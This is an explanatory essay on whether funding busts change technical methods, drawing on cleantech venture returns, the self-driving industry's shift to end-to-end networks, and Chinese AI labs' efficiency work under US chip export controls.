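Thin-film companies were part of a larger boom in clean technology. Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan found in *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (2016) that venture capital firms put more than $25 billion into the sector between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it. More than 90% of the companies first funded after 2007 failed to return the money invested in them.

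The researchers looked at each company's "A-round", usually its first large sale of shares to venture investors, and followed the results to the end of 2014. They divided the companies by what they were trying to sell:

| Type of company | Approximate return on each dollar |
|---|---|
| New materials, chemicals or processes | 17 cents |
| New combinations of existing hardware | 5 cents |
| Software | $3.50 |
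| Financing and building projects with proven technology | 25 cents |
| Other, such as efficiency consultants | 20 cents |

The figures are estimates because companies often don't publish how much they raised or sold for. The researchers assumed that A-round investors typically owned 12% of a company when it was sold or listed. They counted a company as worthless if it had gone three years without a sale, a share listing or new funding. The software result relied heavily on Nest, the maker of a smart thermostat, which Google bought for $3.2 billion.

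Investors could also earn a good return from a technology that failed. Kior, which made fuel from plant waste, listed its shares in 2011, giving its early investors a chance to profit, but went bankrupt three years later.

But the differences are too large to dismiss. Gaddy and colleagues argue that new energy materials were a poor match for venture capital, whose investors usually want to sell within three to five years. The scientific problems took longer than that to solve, and companies had to build factories while the research was still under way. They then had to sell at commodity prices, which left little money for further research. Investors might therefore spend hundreds of millions of dollars before learning whether an idea worked, around ten times as much as for a similar bet on software.

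Medical start-ups also need a lot of money and time, but large drug companies often buy them before they have a finished product. Energy companies were less willing to buy start-ups that early. Shell said in 2009 that it would stop investing in wind and solar, and BP left the solar industry in 2011.

Investors supplied the first rounds for 16 new cleantech companies in 2006 and for over 100 in 2008, according to Clean Energy Trust's *Silicon Valley, Cleantech Don't Mix*. The number then fell to about 25 a year. Losses on one difficult technology made investors prefer easier businesses to other difficult technologies. In 2010, a year before Solyndra's bankruptcy, Global Venturing's *Venture capital troubles in clean energy* reported that Shikhar Ghosh and Ramana Nanda of Harvard Business School had noticed a shift from radical energy production technologies to software, efficiency, storage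 and transport.

### Cheap inputs and cheap competitors

The two busts suggest that when an expensive product becomes cheap, newcomers who build on it gain and those who compete with it lose. YouTube needed network capacity, so it benefited when prices fell. Solyndra was hurt by falling prices for silicon panels because it sold a substitute for them. A new AI method might face both effects if it could run on surplus chips but had to compete with cheap language models.

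The distinction would be less useful if companies that competed with a cheap product failed no more often than similar companies that did not. There is some evidence of this in the cleantech study, where companies that combined existing hardware lost even more of their investors' money than those developing new materials. One of them was Better Place, which raised nearly $1 billion for electric cars and charging stations and did not compete with silicon panels. Gaddy and colleagues acknowledge the fall in panel prices but conclude that most cleantech companies failed for reasons unrelated to outside economic trends.

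Teligent's bankruptcy raises a similar doubt about telecoms. The company was building a network of antennas to connect offices without running a cable to each one. It was competing in the last mile, where fibre was still scarce, and ran out of funding before finishing the network. A shortage of capital can therefore ruin a rival method even if the standard one has not become cheap.

The distinction would also be weaker if companies that built on the cheap product did not benefit. Companies that financed and built solar projects could buy cheaper panels every year, yet they returned only a quarter of their investors' money. Perhaps they had to pass the savings on to customers because their competitors could buy the same panels. If so, low prices would help a technology spread more reliably than they would help any particular company.

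Cheap silicon hurt CIGS companies, and cheap fibre reduced the cost of sending data. But the distinction is better at identifying who gets an advantage than at explaining who survives. It also comes from two cases whose outcomes were already known. A fair test would need more busts and a list of the newcomers in each, drawn up before prices fell.

### Perez's theory and the study of 51 innovations

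In her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, the economist Carlota Perez gives a broader account of why busts can be useful. She describes five successive revolutions since the 1770s: the mechanised factories of the Industrial Revolution, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and mass production, and computing and telecommunications. Each took about half a century to spread through the economy.

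In Perez's installation period, financial investors lead a rush into the new technology and pay for far more of it than customers yet need, which ends in a crash. Governments and businesses then change their rules and habits to suit the technology. In the deployment period that follows, established producers with real customers take the lead, and companies put the technology to use across the economy.

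British railways fit this account well. Odlyzko describes the railway mania of the 1840s as the largest technology bubble in history relative to the size of the economy. Investors lost heavily, but nearly all the lines they paid for were used. Telecoms fibre fits less neatly because so much of it went unused. Perez later treated the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as parts of one long turning point, which shows how hard it can be to tell which period an economy is in.

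She also doesn't think every expensive building project prepares the way for deployment. Infrastructure such as a railway gives businesses access to more customers. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, she says AI data centres are more like very expensive steel plants, because they make a product that companies sell over the existing internet.

For *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and colleagues examined the share prices of companies that brought to market 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. They defined a bubble as a rapid rise in price followed by a fall. According to *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, they found bubbles in 37 of the innovations, or 73%.

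The companies also raised more money from shareholders during bubbles. According to Wealth Professional's *Study of 175 years of data reveals insights*, this was associated with faster and stronger growth in awareness of the innovation, even after the bubble burst. Their shares beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end. Most successful technologies seem to have had a bubble, so a bubble is weak evidence that a technology will fail.

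But we can't learn from either Perez or the share price study whether a crash leads to a change of method. Perez's revolutions are too broad, since expert systems, hidden Markov models and neural networks all belong to her age of computing, and one could completely replace another without affecting her account. She also assumes that the technology installed before the crash is the one that spreads afterwards.

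The study of 51 innovations starts with those that became important, so it would probably miss a method that researchers abandoned after a crash. It also measures share prices and money raised, which are weak evidence of what researchers worked on next. To find out whether crashes change methods, somebody would have to list the competing methods before each crash, including those that later disappeared, and track the people and money that left them.

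## Self-driving cars, 2018 to 2026

Self-driving cars offer a small version of that test. Investment in them fell by more than half in 2022, when the industry already had two competing methods, and most of the companies are easy to trace. The older method divides driving among several programs and relies on detailed maps. The newer one trains a single neural network to drive from the car's sensor data.

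### The fall in investment after 2021

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, started charging passengers for rides near Phoenix in 2018. Carmakers and venture investors spent heavily to catch up, and funding for self-driving start-ups peaked in 2021.

| Year | Funding for self-driving start-ups |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $12.7 billion |
| 2022 | $5.9 billion |
| 2023 | $5.7 billion |
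| 2024 | $3.5 billion by June, before Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October |
| 2025 | $5.9 billion |
| First months of 2026 | $21.4 billion |

Most of these figures come from Crunchbase, a company that tracks start-up funding. CryptoRank republished the earlier ones, and Kikar HaShabbat's *השקעות שוברות שיאים* (2026) gives those for 2025 and 2026. Other counts differ. Oliver Wyman's *Mobility startup investment favors EV-related tech* reports $9.2 billion for 2022 and $7 billion for 2023, so by that measure funding was still falling quickly in 2023.

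Waymo raised $16 billion, three-quarters of the record total for 2026. Excluding Waymo, Shield AI (a military drone company) and Wayve (a British start-up) leaves less than $2 billion. Vidal and Gupta (2026) counted $23.26 billion by late April, but they included $1.75 billion for a maker of unmanned boats. According to Kikar HaShabbat, funding outside the very large deals has stayed between $2 billion and $2.8 billion a year since 2022. The downturn has therefore not ended for most small companies.

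Share prices fell along with the funding. *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022) cited a Crunchbase study of 14 recently listed companies, which had lost 81% of their value on average. Oreskovic thought the industry's future depended on whether rich owners such as Alphabet, General Motors (GM), Apple and Amazon would also give up. Investors were still interested in other kinds of AI. The same article reported that Stability AI, which made an image generator, had just raised $101 million, and that Jasper, which sold a writing tool, had raised $125 million.

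### Argo AI and Cruise

Argo AI began with a $1 billion investment, and Ford backed it from 2017. In 2020 Volkswagen added $1 billion in cash and its self-driving unit, which it valued at $1.6 billion. About a year later Argo was considering selling shares to the public.

In October 2022 Ford stopped funding the self-driving company Argo AI, and Volkswagen followed. *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022) reports that Argo could not find other investors. Argo had employed more than 2,000 people that summer. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said that a return on full self-driving was more than five years and billions of dollars away. On the company's earnings call, chief executive Jim Farley estimated that the industry had invested over $100 billion without producing a profitable business at scale (quoted in CUNY, *Ford moves ahead with aggressive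 electric vehicle goals*, 2022).

Ford still had money to spend, but moved it from Argo AI to driver assistance, which helps a person who remains responsible for the car. *Ford reports net loss on decision to shift spending from Argo AI* (Lienert and White, 2022) says carmakers were also under pressure to pay for electric vehicles. In the same month, Volkswagen agreed to a €2.4 billion deal with the Chinese company Horizon Robotics. It also kept its plan to start a self-driving ride service in Hamburg by 2025, with another partner replacing Argo.

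GM did the opposite at first and increased its investment in Cruise, its robotaxi company. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise stopped its service. GM's executives spent the next year promising that the robotaxis would return (Mathews, 2024, *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*).

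On December 10, 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business. It had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM (2024) blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year and moved Cruise's engineers to driver assistance.

Waymo was the main competitor. PYMNTS's *Waymo and WeRide Raise Funds for Continued Autonomous Vehicle Development* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had led Waymo's $5.6 billion round six weeks earlier. By then Waymo was providing 100,000 paid trips a week, ten times as many as a year before, while Cruise had no service.

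A robotaxi company therefore needed a rich owner to get through these years, but having one did not guarantee survival. Apple could have afforded to continue more easily than almost any other company, yet it cancelled its car in 2024.

### From separate programs to one network

In the older, modular design, each program passes its results to the next. Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked van. A detection program uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) to identify the cyclist and work out their position and speed. A prediction program estimates how likely the cyclist is to swerve around the van. A planning program then compares possible paths for the car, using a formula that engineers have written. A very simple one would be:

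cost = 1,000 × probability of a collision + seconds of delay

If overtaking at once has a 1% chance of a collision, its penalty is 10. If waiting four seconds reduces that chance to 0.1%, the penalty is 5 (1 for the collision risk plus 4 for the delay), so the car waits.

Engineers can inspect each step, which helps them find the cause of a mistake. But each program receives only what the previous one reports. A human driver might notice the cyclist glancing over their shoulder. If the detection program reports only position and speed, the planner cannot account for the glance. Engineers also have to keep adjusting the formula for new situations, much as speech researchers once had to keep adding rules.

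The maps are another expense. They record lanes, kerbs and traffic lights to within centimetres, so the car can locate itself precisely and check for signals in the right places. Somebody has to survey each city before the service opens and update the map when the roads change.

In an end-to-end system, one network turns sensor data directly into a path for the car. The simplest way to train it is to copy human drivers. The training software adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the average of this error over many recordings:

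error = ‖f(s; θ) − a‖²

Here s is the sensor data, f(s; θ) is the path the network outputs, and a is the path the human took. Backpropagation carries the correction back to the part of the network that processes the camera images. If a glance over the shoulder helps to predict what a good driver does next, the network can learn to use it without anyone defining what a glance is.

This idea long predates the fall in investment. In the late 1980s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon trained a small network called ALVINN to steer a van from camera images, and Nvidia repeated the experiment with a much larger network in 2016. With this method, small errors add up. A car that drifts half a metre toward the kerb is in a position that rarely appears in recordings of careful drivers, so its next decision may be worse. Waymo's researchers reported in December 2018 that 30 million examples, equal to about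 60 days of continuous driving, were not enough for simple copying to work. They had to add artificial mistakes for the network to recover from, and they still used a separate program to detect objects.

### Which companies changed, and when

| Company | Change of method | Money at the time | Kept from the older design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayve | End-to-end from its start in 2017 | About $250 million in total before May 2024 | Little, since it had no earlier system to replace |
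| Tesla | First end-to-end version for customers in early 2024 | $29 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2023 | Ordinary navigation maps and a display of detected objects |
| Waymo | Gradual: an end-to-end research model in 2024, and a jointly trained driving system that it described in December 2025 | Alphabet's support throughout, and $5.6 billion from the October 2024 round | Lidar, radar, detailed maps and a separate check on the planned path |

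Tesla had less to change than Waymo. It had never relied on lidar or centimetre-level maps, and it already used neural networks to interpret camera images. Its 2024 software replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code that had controlled how its cars drove on city streets.

Waymo's 2024 research model, EMMA, was built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. It could process only a few camera images at a time and could not use lidar, so it was not ready to run a taxi. A year later, Waymo described a system in which training corrections pass between the parts as they would in a single network. The parts still produce a list of objects and a layout of the road, which other software can check. City AM's *Wayve raises $1.2bn as self-driving firm gears up for robotaxi launch* contrasts Wayve's single trained system with Waymo's maps and rules. The contrast is fair on the maps but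 understates how much of Waymo's driving is now learned.

### Did scarce money cause the change?

Scarce money does not appear to have caused the change in methods. Wayve chose its method four years before investment peaked in 2021. Tesla and Waymo switched later, but neither was short of money. Argo and Cruise did lose their owners' backing, but they closed before they could complete any such change.

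Advances in neural networks outside self-driving explain the timing better. Waymo could build EMMA on Gemini because Google had already paid to train it for other purposes. Under30CEO's *Autonomous Vehicles Boom* (2026) reports the view of Puneeth Meruva, a partner at the investment firm Trucks VC, that engineers had long wanted a single end-to-end system but large pretrained models had only now made one realistic. New companies can start from free models by Nvidia and Qwen, and those that pitch to his firm have typically raised less than $1 million before their first deployment. Meruva's view fits the dates, though he has an interest in it because he invests in such companies.

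The downturn may still have helped the new method spread. Ford and GM gave up robotaxis for driver assistance, which people expect to use on roads everywhere. A system that needs no detailed maps has an advantage in that market. Wayve sells to it, and Balderton Capital's *Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform* lists Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis among Wayve's investors. The advantage is not decisive, though, since GM's own driver assistance system has long used detailed maps of highways.

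A lack of money could also have ended work on the new method. Wayve raised $200 million in January 2022, as the boom was ending, and had to make it last until 2024. It had a few patient supporters. Observer's *Wayve CEO Alex Kendall Raises $1.5B to Steer Europe’s Robotaxi Dreams* (2026) reports that Kendall pitched the idea to Nvidia's chief executive in a lift in 2018, and that Yann LeCun invested in 2022 after reading one of Kendall's papers. Wayve did not raise a much larger sum until May 2024, when the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank led a round of about $1 billion that also included Nvidia and Microsoft. By then ChatGPT had made investors enthusiastic about neural networks, and Tesla's end-to-end software was on the road.

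Self-driving researchers could borrow from a larger, richer field while their own was short of money. Researchers working on a method that might replace large language models would have no richer branch of AI to borrow from, although they could use the chips that run those models and perhaps parts of the models themselves.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

In early October 2026, Waymo had over 4,000 driverless vehicles in 15 American markets and provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026). It operated in only six markets in February. Most of the fleet is still in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, which together have at least 2,600 vehicles, according to city estimates from Bloomberg cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026).

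The business remains expensive. Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet’s Waymo Nearly Triples Valuation In 2 Years With $16B Raise* (2026) cites an estimate that each Waymo vehicle costs two to three times as much as a Tesla. But investors valued the company at $126 billion in February, up from $45 billion in October 2024.

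Tesla has grown faster than Waymo from a much smaller start. In March 2026 it had between four and eight cars in Austin without a safety monitor, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*. Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* reports that by November 25 Tesla had registered 1,556 driverless vehicles in Texas and was operating in eight cities. Waymo had registered 1,321 in the state a week earlier. The registration counts overstate Tesla's position, because a registered car may not be carrying passengers and most of Waymo's fleet is outside Texas.

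Wayve is further behind as a taxi service. It raised another $1.2 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $8.6 billion, with up to $300 million more from Uber if it meets certain targets. Wayve (2026) announced its first public rides with Uber in London in September, still under human supervision.

Consolidation fits best of the three outcomes. Argo closed and GM ended Cruise's robotaxi work, but the technology did not stall overall, since Waymo's paid trips grew about fiftyfold in the three years to October 2026. Waymo and Tesla now run most American robotaxis, and Amazon's Zoox runs a smaller service. Unusually, the survivors also changed their methods. Tesla replaced much of its driving software, and Waymo kept its maps and object detection as components of a system that learns more of the task.

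Alphabet could afford to wait for Waymo because robotaxis cost little compared with frontier AI. Waymo's $16 billion funding round would cover, on average, less than two months of the payments that Anthropic has committed to make from late 2027 to 2030.

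## Chinese laboratories under chip export controls

Argo AI closed because its owners stopped funding it. Funding for China's AI laboratories has grown since October 2022, when the US government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, but they cannot freely buy the best hardware. An AI downturn would probably reverse these conditions, leaving laboratories with less money but making chips cheaper.

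The Chinese case doesn't perfectly separate a shortage of chips from a shortage of money, because China's companies also have less to spend. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an investor commentary, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the main Chinese technology companies will spend about $102 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, against $764 billion for the American ones. But some analysts think the Chinese figure is growing by over 80% a year, so if Chinese laboratories changed their methods during this period, a loss of funding is unlikely to be the reason.

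### What the controls cover

Nvidia responded to the first restrictions by designing weaker chips for China. One was the H800, which calculates about as fast as Nvidia's H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The US government stopped sales of the H800 a year later and has revised the rules several times since.

By late 2026 Nvidia could sell China its H20 and H200 chips, from the older Hopper generation, if it gave the US government 25% of the revenue. Mahadik reports in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that the newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

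Chinese companies could still rent Blackwell chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to US AI chips. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that chip suppliers now need a licence if a data centre anywhere will provide "significant volumes" of compute to companies with headquarters in China. TechCrunch calculated that the threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The rule, which also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, came too late to affect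 the Chinese models of 2026.

### The size of the compute gap

Researchers compare different chips in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Its capacity is 7% of that of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest.

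According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI's researchers estimated the number of chips at Horinger from satellite images. They measured the cooling equipment, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred the site's electrical power and then its number of chips. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a larger Chinese data centre, which TikTok's owner ByteDance may use, has the computing power of 123,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

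Estimates of China's total computing power are much less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, but its author was confident only that this was within a factor of ten. The Institute for Progress later estimated 4.6 million, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. For comparison, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

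Huawei cannot easily close this gap by making more chips, mainly because it doesn't have enough fast memory. Its chips also use more electricity for the same work. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are 2.5 times as efficient, so a Chinese data centre with the same power supply would do 40% as much computing.

### How DeepSeek saved compute and memory

DeepSeek, a laboratory that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, became the best-known example of doing more with limited hardware. It released its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes three important ways to save compute and memory.

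V3 first reduces the number of weights that it uses for each token, or fragment of text. Every layer of a transformer has an attention part, which collects information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. V3's router gives each of 256 experts a score between 0 and 1 and picks the eight highest. The layer then calculates:

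output = u + shared(u) + Σ gᵢ × expertᵢ(u)

Here u is the token's current representation, shared(u) is the output of an expert that processes every token, and gᵢ is a chosen expert's score divided by the sum of the chosen experts' scores. If the router chose only two experts, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, their outputs would get weights of 75% and 25%.

V3 therefore has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. A model that used all 671 billion every time would need roughly 18 times as much computing. It would probably also be better, so the reduction in computing for the same quality is smaller.

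With this method, if the router keeps choosing the same experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. To counter this, DeepSeek adds a small number to each expert's score when the router chooses, and the training software lowers that number for busy experts and raises it for idle ones. Tokens also have to travel between chips to reach their experts, which is a particular problem with the H800's slower connections. DeepSeek had the chips exchange one batch of data while they calculated with another.

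V3's second saving is in attention memory. As a transformer reads or writes, it stores a key and a value for every token. It compares the current token with each key to decide how relevant that earlier token is, then collects the values in proportion. This store, the KV cache, can fill most of a chip's memory when texts are long. V3 instead stores one short list of numbers, c, from which it can reconstruct both:

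c = W₁h,  key = W₂c,  value = W₃c

Here h represents the token, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are weights the model learns in training. The model also stores a little information about the token's position. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), this method reduces the cache by up to 93.3%. At that maximum, a 100-gigabyte cache would shrink to less than 7 gigabytes, so the same chips could serve more users or handle longer texts.

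Finally, V3 does most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory and the chips process them faster, but they can represent at most 256 values. If thousands of numbers share one scale, a single large one can make the small ones round to zero. DeepSeek therefore gives each small block of numbers its own scale and regularly moves running totals into 32-bit storage, before rounding errors build up. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists the parts of the model that were too sensitive for 8 bits, including the router and the attention calculation.

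DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would have cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure became famous, but it excludes the cost of all the earlier research and experiments.

Export controls only partly explain these methods. Google researchers had published a large mixture-of-experts model in 2017, and work on low-precision training was about as old. Any company with a large computing bill has a reason to use such methods. The effect of the controls is clearest in DeepSeek's work on communication between chips, since the H800's connections were slow only because of US rules.

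### DeepSeek's 2026 models and the chips behind them

DeepSeek released previews of two V4 models in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), they are still mixture-of-experts transformers but store even less about earlier text.

Some of V4's layers combine several tokens into one stored entry and read only the entries that look most relevant. Others compress the text much more but read all the compressed entries. In the smaller model, V4-Flash, 21 layers select up to 512 entries and 20 compress every 128 tokens into one, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). With a million tokens, each of those 20 layers reads about 7,800 compressed entries. The model also keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed because they usually matter most.

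When processing a million tokens of text, the larger V4-Pro needs 27% of the compute per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needs. V4 also stores its experts' weights in 4 bits, which saves memory but doesn't speed up multiplication on current chips.

| | V3 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 49 billion |
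| Training text | 14.8 trillion tokens | 33 trillion tokens |
| Longest input | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Approximate pretraining operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

The last row uses a common estimate of six operations per active weight per token. By that measure, DeepSeek used about three times as much compute for V4-Pro as for V3, even though it had become more efficient.

It also seems to have had better chips than the controls were supposed to allow. On November 12, 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published his evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers, arranged in a way that depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training leaves a few of these numbers almost unchanged. DePue compared those few with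 what different chips would have produced and found that both V4 models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and MiniMax-M3 matched Blackwell. The newest models he could read from Alibaba, Tencent and several others matched the older Hopper generation.

According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights in a test on real hardware, while an H100 could not. This is strong evidence that training began on Blackwell chips, but DeepSeek could have moved it to other chips afterwards. The test also doesn't show whether DeepSeek smuggled the chips or legally rented them abroad. By mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the hardware tests.

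Huawei's chips have been more useful for running models than for training them. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, all for inference. In June, a Huawei-led team claimed to have done the later stages of training DeepSeek's largest model on 1,000 Ascend chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). DeepSeek may also make Huawei's chips the main hardware for training V5, according to an unconfirmed report (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

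### Linear attention and MiniMax's retreat

Other Chinese laboratories have moved further from the standard transformer. In ordinary attention, every token looks back at all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. DeepSeek has made this cheaper, but its models' stored record still grows with the text. Linear attention replaces the growing record with a table of fixed size, S. In its simplest form, the model updates the table and reads from it like this:

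Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ,  output = Sₜqₜ

The model adds each token's value v to the table in a pattern set by its key k, and uses a query q to look information up. The table's size is fixed, so the millionth token takes no more work than the tenth. But all the tokens share that limited space, so new information blurs the old. Newer versions correct what the table already holds for a key and let old entries fade, but they still can't store everything exactly.

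Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from autumn 2025, are hybrids with three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. The full-attention layers can still retrieve exact details from much earlier in the text. Moonshot reported that its design reduced the cache by up to 75% and generated text up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens.

MiniMax tried a more extreme mixture in January 2025, with seven linear layers for each full one, but returned to full attention in its M2 model that October. Its team said that small hybrid models had matched full-attention ones on standard tests, but larger hybrids were worse at multi-step reasoning. The software for linear attention was also less mature, and common ways of speeding up inference didn't yet work well with it. The linear layers' table was sensitive to low-precision storage. The team still expected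 linear attention to become more attractive as texts got longer and compute became scarcer.

MiniMax's experience suggests that a chip shortage can also discourage new architectures. A laboratory may not learn that a design is worse until it has trained a large model, and one with few chips can risk fewer such failures.

### Why new designs have to suit the chips

Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations on only 34 million input numbers. Loading a number from memory is slow compared with arithmetic, but the chip can use each number thousands of times once it is loaded. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips all have special circuits for matrix multiplication, and most of the computation in transformers consists of large matrix multiplications.

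The simplest form of linear attention runs inefficiently on AI chips because it must update the table one token at a time and does little arithmetic with each number it loads. Researchers therefore divide the text into chunks of, for example, 64 tokens, use matrix multiplication within each chunk, and pass the table from one chunk to the next. For a million-token text, this reduces the number of sequential steps from a million to about 15,600. Moonshot chose a restricted form of its update rule partly because it reduced the computation needed for this method.

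Even small departures from matrix multiplication can slow a model down. DeepSeek recommends replacing one of the transformer's minor functions because it includes exponentials and divisions, which can hold up the matrix multiplications around it. A design that can't be adapted in this way might run slower than a transformer even if it needs far fewer operations in theory.

Software adds to the problem. Programmers have spent years optimising transformers for Nvidia's chips, while Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. A laboratory that moves to Ascend chips already has much of its software to rebuild, which is a good reason to keep a familiar architecture. This is another example of Hooker's hardware lottery, which export controls may have strengthened.

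### How far Chinese models are behind

DeepSeek, Moonshot and several other Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. The best American models are closed. DeepSeek estimated that its V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese models in general lag by about 6.5 months. He also cites a joint US-UK assessment that found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well below the latest American models in cyber capabilities.

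A lag of 6.5 months is surprisingly small, since the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training. It calculates that this advantage should put American laboratories about 13 months ahead, and that Chinese laboratories close half of that gap through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The estimate is uncertain and comes from an organisation that wants tighter controls, and China's embassy has called accusations of distillation against Moonshot unfounded. But if the estimate is even roughly right, efficient design accounts for less of China's success than DeepSeek's fame suggests.

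So far, chip scarcity has led Chinese laboratories to make existing methods more efficient. They still pretrain large networks on text and improve them with reinforcement learning, and even their hybrid models, which use linear attention, keep some full-attention layers. The best argument for a deeper change is that the hybrids could eventually drop those layers, but MiniMax moved toward full attention instead, and DeepSeek's attention is still recognisably a transformer's.

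The controls were also a weak test of the effects of real scarcity. DeepSeek had thousands of good chips in 2024 and apparently had Blackwell chips by 2026. Money helped companies get around the shortage by renting chips abroad or building with Huawei's. Laboratories in a downturn would have the same reason to economise, but less money to pay the engineers who make models more efficient.

### Would an American crash favour China?

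Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China would gain in the long term if an AI bubble burst. American companies, short of money, would raise prices and turn to defence contracts and wealthy customers. Chinese developers rely on a wider mix of state investment, subsidies and private capital, so they would be better able to continue. They could then offer cheap open models to countries that American companies had neglected. Once governments and businesses had built these models into their infrastructure, switching would be expensive. Chatham House calls this only one hypothetical future.

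The argument is most convincing about adoption. A model that is six months behind is good enough for many uses, and businesses under financial pressure would have more reason to choose it. But later events have weakened the argument's starting point, Chatham House's view that language models were reaching a plateau and that their makers had no clear route to profit. American models continued to improve in 2026, and Anthropic came close to breaking even on its operations.

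China's dependence on the United States is a more serious objection. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of China's AI compute in 2027. If distillation matters as much as the institute thinks, Chinese laboratories would also lose a source of improvement when American models stopped advancing. They could catch up with the best American model, but going beyond it would require more compute of their own. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake China's ambitions and resources for useful capabilities.

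A crash would not affect all American developers equally. Google could keep funding model training from its advertising income, and might buy chips and hire researchers cheaply from weaker rivals. Chinese companies would also want the surplus chips, especially those already in Southeast Asian data centres. How many they could rent would depend on how strictly the US government enforced its November rule.

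## The AI market fall of autumn 2026

American AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and some investors feared that the money for new data centres would run out. By December 4 that had not happened. Anthropic had completed the largest share offering in history, and large technology companies were still announcing data centres. But lenders had become much warier of neoclouds, and OpenAI was struggling to raise as much as it wanted.

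### From the October record to early December

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, reached a record on October 6, though chip shares had peaked in June. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* reports that investors doubted AI spending, which some estimates put at over $1 trillion for 2026, would earn a return quickly enough. They also disliked how much of the construction depended on debt. CzechCrunch's *OpenAI zažilo nečekanou věc* reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, lost more than $2 trillion in market value during October.

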